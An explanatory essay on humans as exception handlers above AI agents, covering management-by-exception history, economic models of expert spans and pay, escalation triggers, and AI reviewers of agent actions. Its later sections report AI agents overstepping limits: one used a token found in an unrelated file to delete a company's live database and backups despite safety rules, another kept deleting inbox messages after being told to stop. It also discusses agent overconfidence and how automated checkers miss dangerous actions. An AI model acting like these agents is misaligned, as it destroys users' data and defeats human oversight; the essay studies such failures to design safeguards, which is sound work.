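# Humans as exception handlers at the top of hierarchies of AI agents

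## Management by exception, from factories to AI agents

In management by exception, workers settle ordinary cases on their own and a manager handles only the unusual ones. American factories already practised it when the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor named it in 1903, and project managers still use it. In its newest form, the workers are AI systems. People above them act as exception handlers, taking the cases that the systems lack the ability or authority to settle.

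In an invented example, an insurer's AI systems handle 100,000 claims a day. They settle 96,000 on their own and pass the other 4,000 to people, so the people at the top see one claim in 25.

### Terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each step. For example, a shop's returns agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the date against the returns policy, sends a postage label and pays the refund.

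An *exception* is a case that goes to someone else because the usual handler cannot settle it or is not allowed to. The handler can be a person or a machine. For example, a cashier who may refund up to £50 has to call the supervisor about a £300 coat. The cashier knows how to refund the coat but does not have permission, which is why the definition covers permission as well as ability.

*Escalation* means passing a case from an AI agent to a person. For example, a bank's chat agent escalates when it connects a customer to the fraud team after she reports withdrawals she never made. The *escalation rate* is the share of all cases that are escalated, which is 4% at the insurer.

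In *review*, a person checks work that the AI agent has marked as finished. For example, an editor reads through a machine-translated leaflet before it goes to the printer.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers two different jobs, solving an escalated case and reviewing a finished one. A claims handler solving an escalated case might receive a claim for a flooded cellar, find that two clauses in the policy conflict, and have to work out an answer. A reviewer is given an answer, such as a letter that rejects the claim and gives reasons, and has to check it for mistakes. If the agent is good, there usually aren't any, so it is easy to skim the letter.

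The two jobs also draw on different cases. The solver sees only the claims that are escalated, while a reviewer can pick from the 96,000 settled claims, at random if she likes. She can therefore find a *missed exception*, a case that the AI settled but should have sent to a person. In practice the jobs overlap. When an agent escalates a claim with a recommended decision, the person who receives it is supposed to solve it but may only glance over the recommendation.

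### Taylor's manager and his assistant

Taylor set out the principle in a paper for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which later became the book *Shop Management* (1911). He thought it was common, and sad, to see the manager of a big company "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", putting his initials on every sheet and believing that he was keeping in close touch with the business.

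Under the exception principle, the manager receives only condensed reports, which together cover every part of the management and always compare present figures with earlier ones. Before he sees them, an assistant marks each departure from past averages or from the standards, including the especially good ones as well as the especially bad. The manager then needs only a few minutes to see how things are going, and Taylor wrote that he spends the time saved on broad policy and on studying the character and fitness of the important men under him.

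Later uses of the idea tend to drop two details of this scheme. The first is that managers should hear about unusually good results as well as bad ones. A foreman whose shop suddenly doubles its output may have found a better method or may be skipping inspections, and the manager ought to know either way. The second is that Taylor's exceptions were figures in reports, not single jobs. The insurer's 4,000 escalated claims are individual cases that somebody must decide. An exception of Taylor's sort would be a line in a weekly report showing that the agents now reject twice as many burst-pipe claims as they did a month ago. An insurer needs both kinds, since each of those rejections might look ordinary on its own.

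Taylor wrote that the principle was already coming into wider use, though only in isolated cases and mostly among people who did not recognize it as a general principle. Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked on exceptions. Bittel's *Management by exception* (1964) devoted a whole book to the principle, with a subtitle about systematizing and simplifying the managerial job. Economists have since built a formal theory of *knowledge hierarchies*, organizations in which less knowledgeable workers try each problem first and experts handle the ones they cannot solve.

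### Tolerances in project management

Project managers apply the principle through written limits called tolerances. Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, a British government reference, defines a tolerance as the agreed deviation above or below a plan's baseline that does not require escalation to the next level of management. Tolerances can apply to schedule, cost, quality, scope, benefit and risk.

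PRINCE2, a widely used project management method, bases its chain of command on limits, called tolerances. In an example from PRINCE2 wiki's *Manage by Exception*, a project has a cost tolerance of 10% and its costs rise by 2%. The project manager handles the overrun without involving the project board, the group of senior people the manager reports to. Each level sets limits for the level below it. The board sets them for the whole project and for each stage, and team managers get limits for their own work packages.

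According to *Understanding tolerances in PRINCE2® Project Management* (2025), by the training company ILX, if the board has authorized a stage with a cost tolerance of 5% either way, the project manager must escalate as soon as the stage looks likely to go outside that tolerance. The manager then sends the board an exception report, which Oxford Brookes University's *Exception report* describes as containing the facts, the impact on the project, the options for limiting the damage and a recommendation.

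Much of this carries over to AI agents. An insurer can set a written limit on the claims an agent may settle, and require the agent to pass larger claims to a person along with the facts and the options. The forecast is harder to copy. A cost overrun builds up over weeks, which leaves time for a warning, but an agent may approve and pay a claim within the same minute, so the insurer has to catch a doubtful claim before the agent acts on it.

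### What the principle has always needed

Management by exception first requires a standard, because an exception is a departure from one. Taylor put standards before everything else. In *Shop Management* he reported that almost every machine shop in the country had tools made from a dozen different steels, often with no way to tell them apart. A machinist could cut a given metal at, say, sixty feet a minute with the best treated steel, but at only twelve with the best carbon steel. In such a shop, a report that one lathe runs at a fifth of its neighbour's speed is useless to the manager, because either the machinist or the tool could be at fault. Taylor preferred tools that were all second-class to a mix of mostly first-class tools and some worse ones.

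Taylor also described shops that had no standard, where many owners let each workman choose his own methods and said that they held him responsible for the results. He estimated that in ninety-nine out of a hundred such shops, the workman did choose his methods, but nobody called him to account until the work was bad enough to be nearly a scandal. Without a standard, a manager hears about only the worst exceptions, and hears about them late.

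Writers on management were slow to say how large a departure has to be to count as an exception. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that very little in the literature explained what an exception was, and argued that nobody could manage by exception without a definition. Lewis defined an exception as a significant change with an identifiable cause. The word "significant" excludes random ups and downs. The second condition needs more care, because the cause may not be known at first. If the insurer's agents reject more claims than usual on a Tuesday, the cause may be a storm, a new kind of fraud or a software fault. An unexplained change like this should still go up the line so that someone can look for the cause.

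Next, something has to spot the departures. In Taylor's scheme, the assistant did this, having neither done the work nor been responsible for it. But the assistant's figures came from the workmen, and Taylor knew they would not fill in their cards carefully without a reason, so he put the report and the pay on the same card. A workman who left something out got his card back, and the planning room did not enter his pay until the card was right. Project management gives up some of the assistant's independence, because the project manager both runs the work and makes the forecast that determines whether the board hears of trouble.

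The width of the limits matters as much as who applies them. ILX warns that tight limits leave the project manager no room for normal variation and that wide ones can delay escalation.

The last requirement is a manager with the time and knowledge to act. Taylor's principle gave managers time, and their knowledge came from work on the shop floor. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, Taylor trained "speed bosses", foremen who taught the men to cut metal fast. Most had been gang bosses or the best workmen, and each spent three weeks to two months running a lathe by the new method. Taylor found that explanation and theory did little to persuade them, and that they were convinced when they did the work themselves.

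Management by exception has always had a weakness, which is that the manager sees only what the filter lets through. Taylor promised him a full view of the business in a few minutes, but that view leaves out whatever the assistant fails to mark. If the assistant does not know that a certain kind of fault exists, the manager will not learn of it from the reports, and a quiet week looks the same to him whether nothing went wrong or nobody noticed. The swamped manager whom Taylor pitied had a small advantage here, since he might stumble on something that nobody had thought to mark, though he read little of the paper he initialed.

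### When the worker is an AI agent

The insurer could keep Taylor's separation by giving the filtering to a fixed rule, a second system or a person. Often, however, the agent that decides the claim also decides whether the claim is too hard for it, so both judgements can fail together. For example, an agent that misreads an exclusion in a policy for burst pipes may decide the claim wrongly and also fail to escalate it, because the case looks simple under that reading. The claims handlers receive only the cases the agent flagged as difficult, so the errors it made without any sign of difficulty stay among the 96,000. A project manager can misjudge his own project in the same way, but the mistake affects only one project and he risks his career, whereas an agent has no career or pay card to lose.

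The insurer can also copy its agents at will, which Taylor could not do with foremen. About two out of three of the men he taught the work either left or proved unsatisfactory, and he could not tell in advance which ones would succeed. He also believed that good management required many people who did not work with their hands. He compared three large and successful companies and found that the French and German works had one "non-producer" for every six or seven manual workers, and the American works had one for about seven. A fourth works, notorious for bad management, had one for about eleven. Four companies prove little, and Taylor's non-producers included salesmen and watchmen as well as foremen, but the figures show the kind of ratio he had in mind. Agents make that ratio obsolete. The insurer could double the number of claims its agents handle by paying for more computing. At the same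 escalation rate, 8,000 claims a day would then reach people instead of 4,000, and the insurer cannot copy its human claims handlers to keep up.

Copying also makes faults harder to notice. Taylor found that no two men worked at exactly the same speed, and that the gap between a first-class man and an average one was very great. That variety was a nuisance to him, but it also made a bad workman stand out as an exception. If one human claims handler misunderstands the burst-pipe exclusion, the mistake affects only her own claims, and eventually a colleague decides a similar claim differently and someone asks why. If 1,000 copies of one agent share the misunderstanding, they all decide such claims the same way and none of them stands out. Comparing their decisions with past averages does not help if the fault was there from the start, because the averages already contain it. The insurer needs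 a standard from outside the agents, such as a sample of claims that experienced people have decided without seeing the agents' answers.

Identical agents also have an advantage, because the insurer can correct a misreading in every copy at once, whereas Taylor had to persuade his men one at a time. It can then have the agents decide the affected claims again. But it has to find the misreading first, and reviewing the escalated claims is a poor way to do that.

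Anyone who designs or evaluates an arrangement like the insurer's faces the same questions. What does economic theory predict for the people who work above AI agents? Which cases must reach a person however confident the agent is, and what algorithm should select the others? The answers determine how many cases arrive each day, and so how many people the insurer has to employ. The same calculation can give reason to suspect that concealed workers are doing part of the job in a service sold as automatic. How well do exception handlers judge the cases they receive, and where will their successors learn the trade if agents do all the beginners' work? Their role can also shrink for reasons that have little to do with how good the agents are, because managers set targets that keep cases away from people and firms want to save money on checking. Finally, how can an auditor or a regulator test whether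 the people at the top are really overseeing the work?

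## What economic theory predicts for people above AI workers

Economists explain management by exception as a way to save experts' time. An expert who did every job from start to finish would spend most of the day on problems that a beginner could solve. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, showed that a knowledge hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is hard to match each problem with somebody who knows how to solve it. The workers at the bottom then need to learn how to solve only the most common or easiest problems.

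The argument depends on it being hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. If anyone could tell at a glance who could solve a problem, a clerk could send each one straight to the right person. The theory is about work in which people find out whether they can solve a problem only by trying. Economists call the knowledge needed for such work tacit, because the people who have it can't write it down as rules. For example, an insurance claims handler may recognize a staged burglary when she reads about one but be unable to list the signs.

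### How many agents one expert can support

Later economists reduced the theory to a simple model, and Ide and Talamàs (2025) added AI to it in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In this model, every problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and all difficulties are equally likely. A worker with knowledge z solves any problem of difficulty z or less, so z is also the share of problems the worker solves, and a worker with z = 0.9 solves nine in ten. A solved problem is worth 1 and an unsolved one is worth 0.

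Each worker attempts one problem per period and fails with probability 1 − z. A worker who fails asks an expert. Each request takes a fraction h of the expert's period, called the helping cost, whether or not the expert knows the answer. Helping takes less time than doing the whole job because the expert only explains the solution and the worker finishes the job.

A team of n workers sends n(1 − z) requests per period, which together take up hn(1 − z) of the expert's time. The firm adds workers until the expert has no time left:

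h × n × (1 − z) = 1, so n = 1/(h(1 − z)).

This n is the expert's span. If h is 0.1, an invented figure, the expert can answer ten requests per period. Workers with z = 0.9 fail at one problem in ten, so it takes 100 of them to produce ten requests. With z = 0.99, it takes 1,000, because the failure rate is a tenth as high. If the insurer's agents escalated exactly the claims they could not settle, 1 − z would be 4%, and with the same h one claims handler could support 250 agents.

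Ide and Talamàs measure computing power in units of human time, so one "agent" is enough computing power to get through as many problems as one person does. A program that works fifty times as fast as a person counts as fifty agents, so a span of 100 agents means two such programs.

The formula also holds h fixed as the agents improve, which favors a larger span. If the problems that defeat a better agent take longer to explain, and h rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while z rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the span only doubles, to 200. The formula also sets the expert's time equal to the average demand, while real staffing needs spare time for mornings when thirty requests arrive together.

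### What the expert earns

Ide and Talamàs study several kinds of firm, including some in which people do the work and ask an AI for help. The relevant kind here is their "bottom-automated" firm, in which the workers are AI agents with a person above them. All the agents have the same knowledge z, because firms can run the best available model on whatever computers they rent.

To find the expert's pay, we first need the rent of an agent. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing is abundant compared with human time, so there are more agents than experts can support and some agents have to work alone. An agent working alone solves z problems per period on average. If the rent were lower than z, firms could profit by running agents alone and would bid the rent up. If it were higher, nobody would run an agent alone. The rent is therefore z.

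Now take an expert with knowledge s, which is greater than z. The agents solve every problem up to difficulty z and the expert solves those between z and s, so a team of n agents solves ns problems and costs nz in rent. Competition leaves the firm no profit, so the rest goes to the expert:

pay = n(s − z) = (s − z)/(h(1 − z)).

The expert answers 1/h requests and can solve a share (s − z)/(1 − z) of them. For example, an expert with s = 0.95 supports 100 agents with z = 0.9. The agents send her ten requests, and she can solve half of them. Together they solve 95 problems and the agents' rent is 90, which leaves 5 for the expert. She would earn 0.95 working alone, so the post pays about five times as much.

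Then the agents improve to z = 0.945. She now has about 182 of them, and they still send her ten requests per period, but she can solve only one in eleven. Her pay falls to 0.91, less than the 0.95 she would earn alone, so she leaves. She breaks even at z = s(1 − h)/(1 − sh), or about 0.9448. Her post disappears while she can still solve problems that the agents can't. In the full model she may also find work helping people who know less than the agents do.

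An expert with s = 1 can solve anything the agents send, so at h = 0.1 she always earns 1/h = 10. Better agents each ask her for help less often, but she takes on more of them. The table compares the two experts at this value of h.

| Agents' knowledge (z) | Agents per expert | Pay if s = 0.95 | Pay if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.93 | 143 | 2.86 | 10 |
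| 0.945 | 182 | 0.91 (0.95 alone) | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | no post | 10 |

These two experts would earn nearly the same working alone, but above agents with z = 0.945, one earns more than ten times what the other could. The model predicts large rewards for the few people who can solve almost everything and a shrinking reward for those who are merely better than the agents. The large rewards end at z = 1, where the agents would never ask for help. Ide and Talamàs leave z = 1 out of their main analysis because the results change abruptly there, but they find that the most knowledgeable people lose from AI in this case.

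Short of that, they find that the most knowledgeable people always earn more than they would without AI if h is low enough, and that people who know exactly as much as the agents always earn less. This is consistent with the table, because the arrival of agents raises the pay of top experts, and each later improvement in the agents reverses part of that gain for any expert whose s is below 1.

Who moves into these posts depends on how good the agents are. If the agents know about as much as the people who used to be workers, some of those people become experts. If the agents know about as much as former experts, some experts go back to routine work. Ide and Talamàs offer thin evidence for this, which they call anecdotal. It includes a 2022 survey in which merger lawyers reported that AI had taken over document review and freed junior lawyers for harder tasks.

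### When there are more agents than problems

The discussion so far has assumed that there is always another problem for another agent to work on. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) compares this case with one in which "opportunities", his term for problems that somebody can assign, run out before computing does.

When computing is scarcer than opportunities, the rent of an agent is z, as above, and everybody has work. In a compute glut, agents outnumber opportunities, so some agents sit idle and the rent of an agent falls to zero. Opportunities become valuable instead. The owner of an opportunity can have an agent attempt it at no charge and expect to gain z, so the owner won't sell it for less. A person who knows less than the agents can't earn back that price and becomes unemployed. Only people who know more than the agents still have jobs, solving exceptions.

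The glut leaves the formula for those experts' pay above agents unchanged but lowers what they can earn alone. An agent and its problem still cost z together, because what used to be the agent's rent is now the price of the problem. Above agents with z = 0.945, the expert with s = 0.95 therefore still earns 0.91. If she works alone, she now has to buy her problems too, which leaves her 0.95 − 0.945 = 0.005. She therefore takes the post she would have refused before, and can keep it until the agents match her.

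That holds only while there are enough problems to keep every expert busy. When there are too few, Garicano notes, employment of experts shrinks as the agents improve. With 10,000 problems per period and h = 0.1, agents with z = 0.9 send up 1,000 requests and need 100 experts, while agents with z = 0.99 send up 100 requests and need ten. A single firm can be in this position even if the wider economy is not. For example, an insurer does not receive more claims because its agents become cheaper, so it will probably use a wider span to employ fewer people.

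Garicano replies that people can prevent mass redundancy by creating new opportunities. Suppose creating one costs C. If C is 0.3 and z is 0.9, entrepreneurs keep creating opportunities until every idle agent has work. The price of an opportunity settles at 0.3, an agent's rent rises to 0.6, and human time has value again because it saves computing. If C is at least z, nobody gains by creating opportunities and the glut remains. Garicano calls C a "packaging cost", the cost of turning a messy need into a task that an agent can attempt. It includes specifying the job, supplying the data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for.

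The mathematics is correct, but it shows that wages stay above zero, not that they stay high. A person who knows no more than the agents can't earn more than an agent's rent, since a firm could use an agent instead. If C is 0.89 and z is 0.9, that rent is 0.01. Garicano also treats C as a constant, but the needs that are easiest to package may run out first.

The predictions above concern autonomous agents, which can attempt a problem without human involvement. Garicano contrasts them with AI in radiology. He wrote in 2025 that demand and wages for radiologists were at record highs, although AI models had outperformed them on some benchmarks by 2017, because liability and the variety of real cases kept a person on every case. When every problem needs a person, abundant computing leaves everyone employed. Pay also becomes more equal, because deep knowledge adds less when people work with a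 very capable machine that is free to use. In his slides *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Garicano labelled the opposite case, where autonomous agents surpass nearly everyone, "Full dystopia (or utopia?)".

A rule requiring a person on every claim replaces exception handling with a different job rather than protecting it. The insurer then needs people in proportion to all 100,000 claims instead of the 4,000 exceptions.

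### When people and machines know different things

The model ranks everyone on a single scale, so an expert can solve every problem that the agents can and some more. Real agents can be better than experts at some tasks and worse at others. An agent might check 900 pages of medical records against a policy faster and better than any claims handler, but fail to see that a claimant's story about his kitchen makes no sense.

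In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) model knowledge as having two dimensions. The machine is stronger in one and the person in the other, and a problem may require both. Either can solve some problems, only the person can solve others, only the machine can solve others still, and some are beyond both. The machine tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to the person, who spends as long on each as on a whole job. In the simpler model, the expert's post was worthwhile because explaining an answer took less time than doing the job. This model removes that saving.

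Ide and Talamàs show that the wage of a person who handles the problems an AI fails to solve equals her chance of solving a problem given that the AI has failed. If skill were measured on a single scale, nobody would take the job on those terms, because the AI would remove only problems she could have solved and leave her with harder ones than average. When skill has two dimensions, the AI also removes problems she would have failed to solve.

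In an example from their proofs, both the person and the machines can solve 10 out of every 100 problems, only the machines can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve 40. Working alone, the person solves 30 in 100. Working above the machines, she receives the 60 they failed to solve and solves 20, or one in three. Her success rate is slightly higher than when she works alone, even though she saves no time on any problem.

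Improvements in the machine can now raise her pay. If the machine gets better at what it already does well, it solves some of the 40 problems she would have failed to solve, and her success rate rises. If it improves where she is stronger, the result depends on which problems it learns to solve. Suppose it learns to solve 20 of those 40 and 5 of the 20 she can solve. She then receives 35 problems and solves 15, so her success rate rises from 33% to 43% and her wage rises, although she receives fewer problems. If it instead learns to solve 4 from each group, she receives 52 and solves 16, or 31%, and her wage falls.

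The value of the person's time also depends on how the agent hands over a case. Some problems need the machine's strength in one dimension and the person's in the other, such as a subsidence claim with difficult survey data and an ambiguous clause. If the agent passes its analysis of the data to the claims handler in a form she can use, the two can settle a claim that neither could settle alone. Ide and Talamàs call this integration, and it always raises the value of the person's time. But perfect integration also rules out the lucky case above. When the machine improves in the person's strong dimension, it only learns to do what the pair could already do together, so her wage falls.

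A common test of whether people still contribute subtracts the success rate of AI alone from that of people and AI working together. In the example, this gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, which looks like a decline, even though the person's success rate on the cases she receives rises from 33% to 43%. The insurer should track both the gap, which measures how often a person was necessary, and her success rate, which measures how well it is using her time.

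### Agents that do not know they have failed

In every version of the model so far, workers know when they have failed. This is reasonable for a mechanic whose engine won't start, but much less reasonable for an AI agent, which can write a fluent letter rejecting a valid claim without recognizing the error.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. All the results showed overconfidence, and some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found a similar pattern in embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body. Eight models first predicted near-complete success, then lowered their estimates as they worked. All eight models' final estimates were more accurate than their initial forecasts,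 but still generally overstated how much they had completed.

A firm can work with overconfident agents as long as they give their failures lower scores than their successes. If an agent reported 90% confidence on the tasks it got right and 70% on those it got wrong, the firm could catch every failure by escalating everything below 80%. The evidence on this is more worrying. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. An agent that has just finished a job has more information about it, but may be no better at telling whether it went wrong. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best match between estimates and results.

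In these formulas, blind spots can increase the expert's span without raising her pay. Suppose that agents with z = 0.9 notice only half of their failures, and that the expert has s = 1 and h = 0.1. Each agent asks for help half as often, so she can support 200 agents instead of 100. They solve 180 problems, send her ten that she solves, and leave ten missed exceptions among the finished work. Her pay is still 10. A manager might well report the larger span as progress, although its only cause is that the agents don't notice some of their mistakes.

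The model counts a missed exception as an unsolved problem worth zero, with no further loss. In practice, a wrongly rejected claim can lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. If each missed exception did as much damage as a solved problem is worth, those ten would cancel everything the expert adds. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, do include such damage, comparing people and AI on costs that cover reliability, compliance and reputational risk. However, they assign each task to whichever is cheaper, and say that their model does not fully describe how exceptional problems travel upward.

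### Work that nobody checks

Workers in the model know when they have failed, so nobody has to check the problems they think they have solved, and the expert spends all day on requests for help. The pay formula therefore includes the value of solving exceptions but not the value of reviewing work.

The span is much smaller if the expert also reviews the agents' work. Suppose she spends a fraction c of her period checking each problem an agent marks as solved. Each agent then takes h(1 − z) + cz of her time. Let c be 0.01, a tenth of the time a request takes. For agents with z = 0.9, the span falls from 100 to 53. For agents with z = 0.99, it falls from 1,000 to 92, and checking takes up about nine-tenths of her time. However good the agents become, she can't support more than about 100 of them, because she still has to check their finished work. She could check only a sample, but then some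 missed exceptions would get through.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds compulsory checking to Garicano's model. In the version closest to the insurer's arrangement, AI does the easier tasks, human workers check all of its work and redo what is wrong, and human experts help the workers with problems they can't solve. For example, AI might do 60% of the tasks and get one in ten of those wrong. If checking a task takes 40% of the time needed to do it by hand, and redoing it takes 80%, the firm still needs 69% of the worker time it used before, so automating 60% of the tasks saves only 31% of that time.

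In this model, the workers who check the AI must know at least as much as it does to spot its errors, so the firm hires fewer, more knowledgeable workers. As the AI takes on more, the number of workers per expert first falls, because the firm needs fewer workers but the experts still get as many questions as before. The number later rises, because the workers know so much that they seldom ask questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that firms that cut their senior staff early may run short of them when they need them for exceptions and quality control.

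Their result counts human workers per expert, while the spans of 100 and 1,000 count AI agents, so it does not refute those figures. It shows, however, that the prediction of ever-wider spans depends on agents whose finished work needs no checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and centres its model on the cost of verification rather than on solving exceptions.

The theory also leaves out the need for permission. Garicano wrote in his slides that these hierarchies "reflect knowledge, not power", and a worker in the model asks for help only when it can't solve the problem. So the cashier would refund the £300 coat, and an agent able to assess a £2 million fire claim would pay it without telling anyone.

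## Choosing which cases must reach a person

Lack of permission is one of several reasons to send a claim to a person. The insurer has to turn each reason into a trigger, a test for whether a claim must be sent to one.

In the invented example, agents escalate 4,000 claims a day for three reasons. They have low confidence in 2,500, another 1,000 involve high stakes, and in 500 the claimant asks for a person. The insurer counts irreversible acts as high stakes and claims unlike any it has seen before as low confidence. It also has people review a random sample of 960 of the 96,000 settled claims. People therefore handle 4,960 claims a day, but the escalation rate is still 4% because the agents had already settled the sampled claims.

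### What each trigger catches and misses

A low-confidence trigger catches cases the agent recognizes as difficult, such as the flooded cellar with two conflicting clauses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments. The trigger misses confident mistakes, and the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured suggests that these are common. A manager who wants fewer escalations can also easily abuse the trigger by lowering the confidence needed to settle a claim without review, and the exceptions missed as a result stay hidden among the settled claims.

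Repeated failure is also a useful sign that a case should reach a person, because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of itself. Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents* summarizes a guide by the AI company OpenAI that recommends bringing in a person when an agent keeps failing at a task.

A high-stakes trigger, such as a limit of £50,000, sends large claims to a person however confident the agent is, but it misses small harms that add up. If the agents underpay 5,000 claims by £40 each in a day, claimants lose £200,000 and no claim comes near the limit. Anyone who knows the limit can also get around it by splitting a £60,000 claim in two.

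A person must check an irreversible act before it happens, because a later check can find a mistake but not repair it. When Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A rule that sends only irreversible acts to a person misses those that people can reverse in theory but seldom do. For example, many claimants never appeal a rejection, even though they can. A firm can exploit this rule by calling every rejection provisional, so that no person has to review it.

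A program that flags claims unlike past ones can catch a new kind of fraud. It can also flag unusual actions by the agents, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* lists automated flags for anomalies among the measures in Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents. The program misses mistakes in ordinary-looking claims, so a fraudster can evade it by copying claims that the insurer has already paid. It can also send thousands of honest claims to human reviewers at once after an unusual storm.

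Claimants know things that the insurer's systems don't, such as whether the water came from a pipe or the river. Letting them ask for a person catches mistakes that they notice and that hurt them, but it misses overpayments, which few people report, and mistakes affecting people who don't know they can ask. Some claimants will ask every time in the hope of a more generous decision, and some firms will make the option hard to find. The insurer's 500 requests a day could therefore mean that most claimants are satisfied or that most can't find the option.

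Reviewing a random sample can uncover missed exceptions of any kind, because nobody has to guess what a mistake will look like. But the insurer samples only one settled claim in a hundred, so most individual mistakes go unreviewed. A fault that affects ten claims a day has about a 10% chance of appearing in a given day's sample and about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in thirty days. The reviewer still has to recognize it, and by then the insurer may have paid. The most common abuse is swapping long files for short ones. A program can prevent this by drawing the sample and recording who reviewed each file.

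### Why stakes and confidence need separate triggers

A designer might merge these two triggers into one score by multiplying the amount at stake by the chance that the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent reports 99.99% confidence on a £2 million fire claim and 70% on a £1,000 theft claim. The expected losses are £200 and £300, so the theft claim goes to a person first.

Both figures rely on the agent's reported confidence. If agents are actually wrong on 1% of the large claims they score this highly, the expected loss on the fire claim is £20,000. The merged score fails when the agent is confidently wrong about something important, which is when a person is most needed. A separate stakes trigger sends the fire claim to a person however confident the agent is.

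*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that having a person review low-confidence cases may add little protection. Yan's experiment used a language model to label what software tools can do, such as spend money or delete files, so that a user could ban a whole category. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools in a banned category. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

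A stakes trigger is also inadequate on its own, since it would let an agent guess on thousands of £200 claims. Either trigger should be enough to escalate a claim.

### Who pulls the trigger

The agent handling a claim has already read the file, so it can judge whether the claim is hard with the least extra work. But that judgment has the same blind spots as the rest of its work, and the agent also has an incentive to avoid review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI optimizes its coding agent, Codex, to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

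A fixed rule sends certain actions to a person whether or not the agent thinks they need review. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks the action "cancel order" as needing approval. When the agent tries to cancel an order, the program pauses until a person approves or rejects the cancellation. However, a fixed rule covers only the cases its author foresaw.

The software that carries out the act must also enforce the rule, because an agent may ignore an instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes a database tool that refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person consents.

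A second AI agent can weigh the context of an action, which a fixed rule can't. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The second agent reviewed them instead and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

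These reviewers also make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer caught about 90% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. The checker in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* missed 17% of 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The checker does not see the agent's messages, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the case goes to a person.

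Only the claimant can judge whether a case needs a person without making errors that are related to the insurer's software. But claimants usually hear of a decision after the agent has made it, which is too late if nobody can undo it. It is sensible to use fixed rules to identify high-stakes cases and irreversible acts, a separate program to identify unfamiliar cases, and both the agent and a separate program to identify doubtful ones. A claimant who asks for a person should then get one regardless of the results of these checks.

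### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. As Aquino recounts in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (2026), the agent, a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database and its backups in nine seconds.

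In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that he had given the agent explicit safety rules. When he asked why it had broken them, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but a wrong guess fits the events.

A fixed rule on irreversible acts would have prevented the deletion, if Railway's own system had held every volume deletion until a person confirmed it. A low-confidence trigger would probably have failed, because the agent could have asked and didn't. A stakes trigger that relied on the agent's judgement would probably have failed too, if the agent took the volume for test data. Reviews prompted by customer requests or random sampling would have come too late.

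Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its API took effect at once, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee described the same difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Because the same act can be reversible by one route and permanent by another, a list of irreversible acts has to cover every route.

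Railway recovered the data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and now delays all deletions by 48 hours. The delay doesn't require anyone's approval, but it gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion. They didn't have that time in April. Watching the screen doesn't give people enough time either. As Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* (2026), a Claude Code agent later deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

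Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. A person would then have had to approve the deletion, but could still have done so without reading the request.

### What asking about everything costs

The simplest way to ensure that every dangerous action reaches a person is to ask a person about every action. Claude Code used to come close to this by default, asking before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

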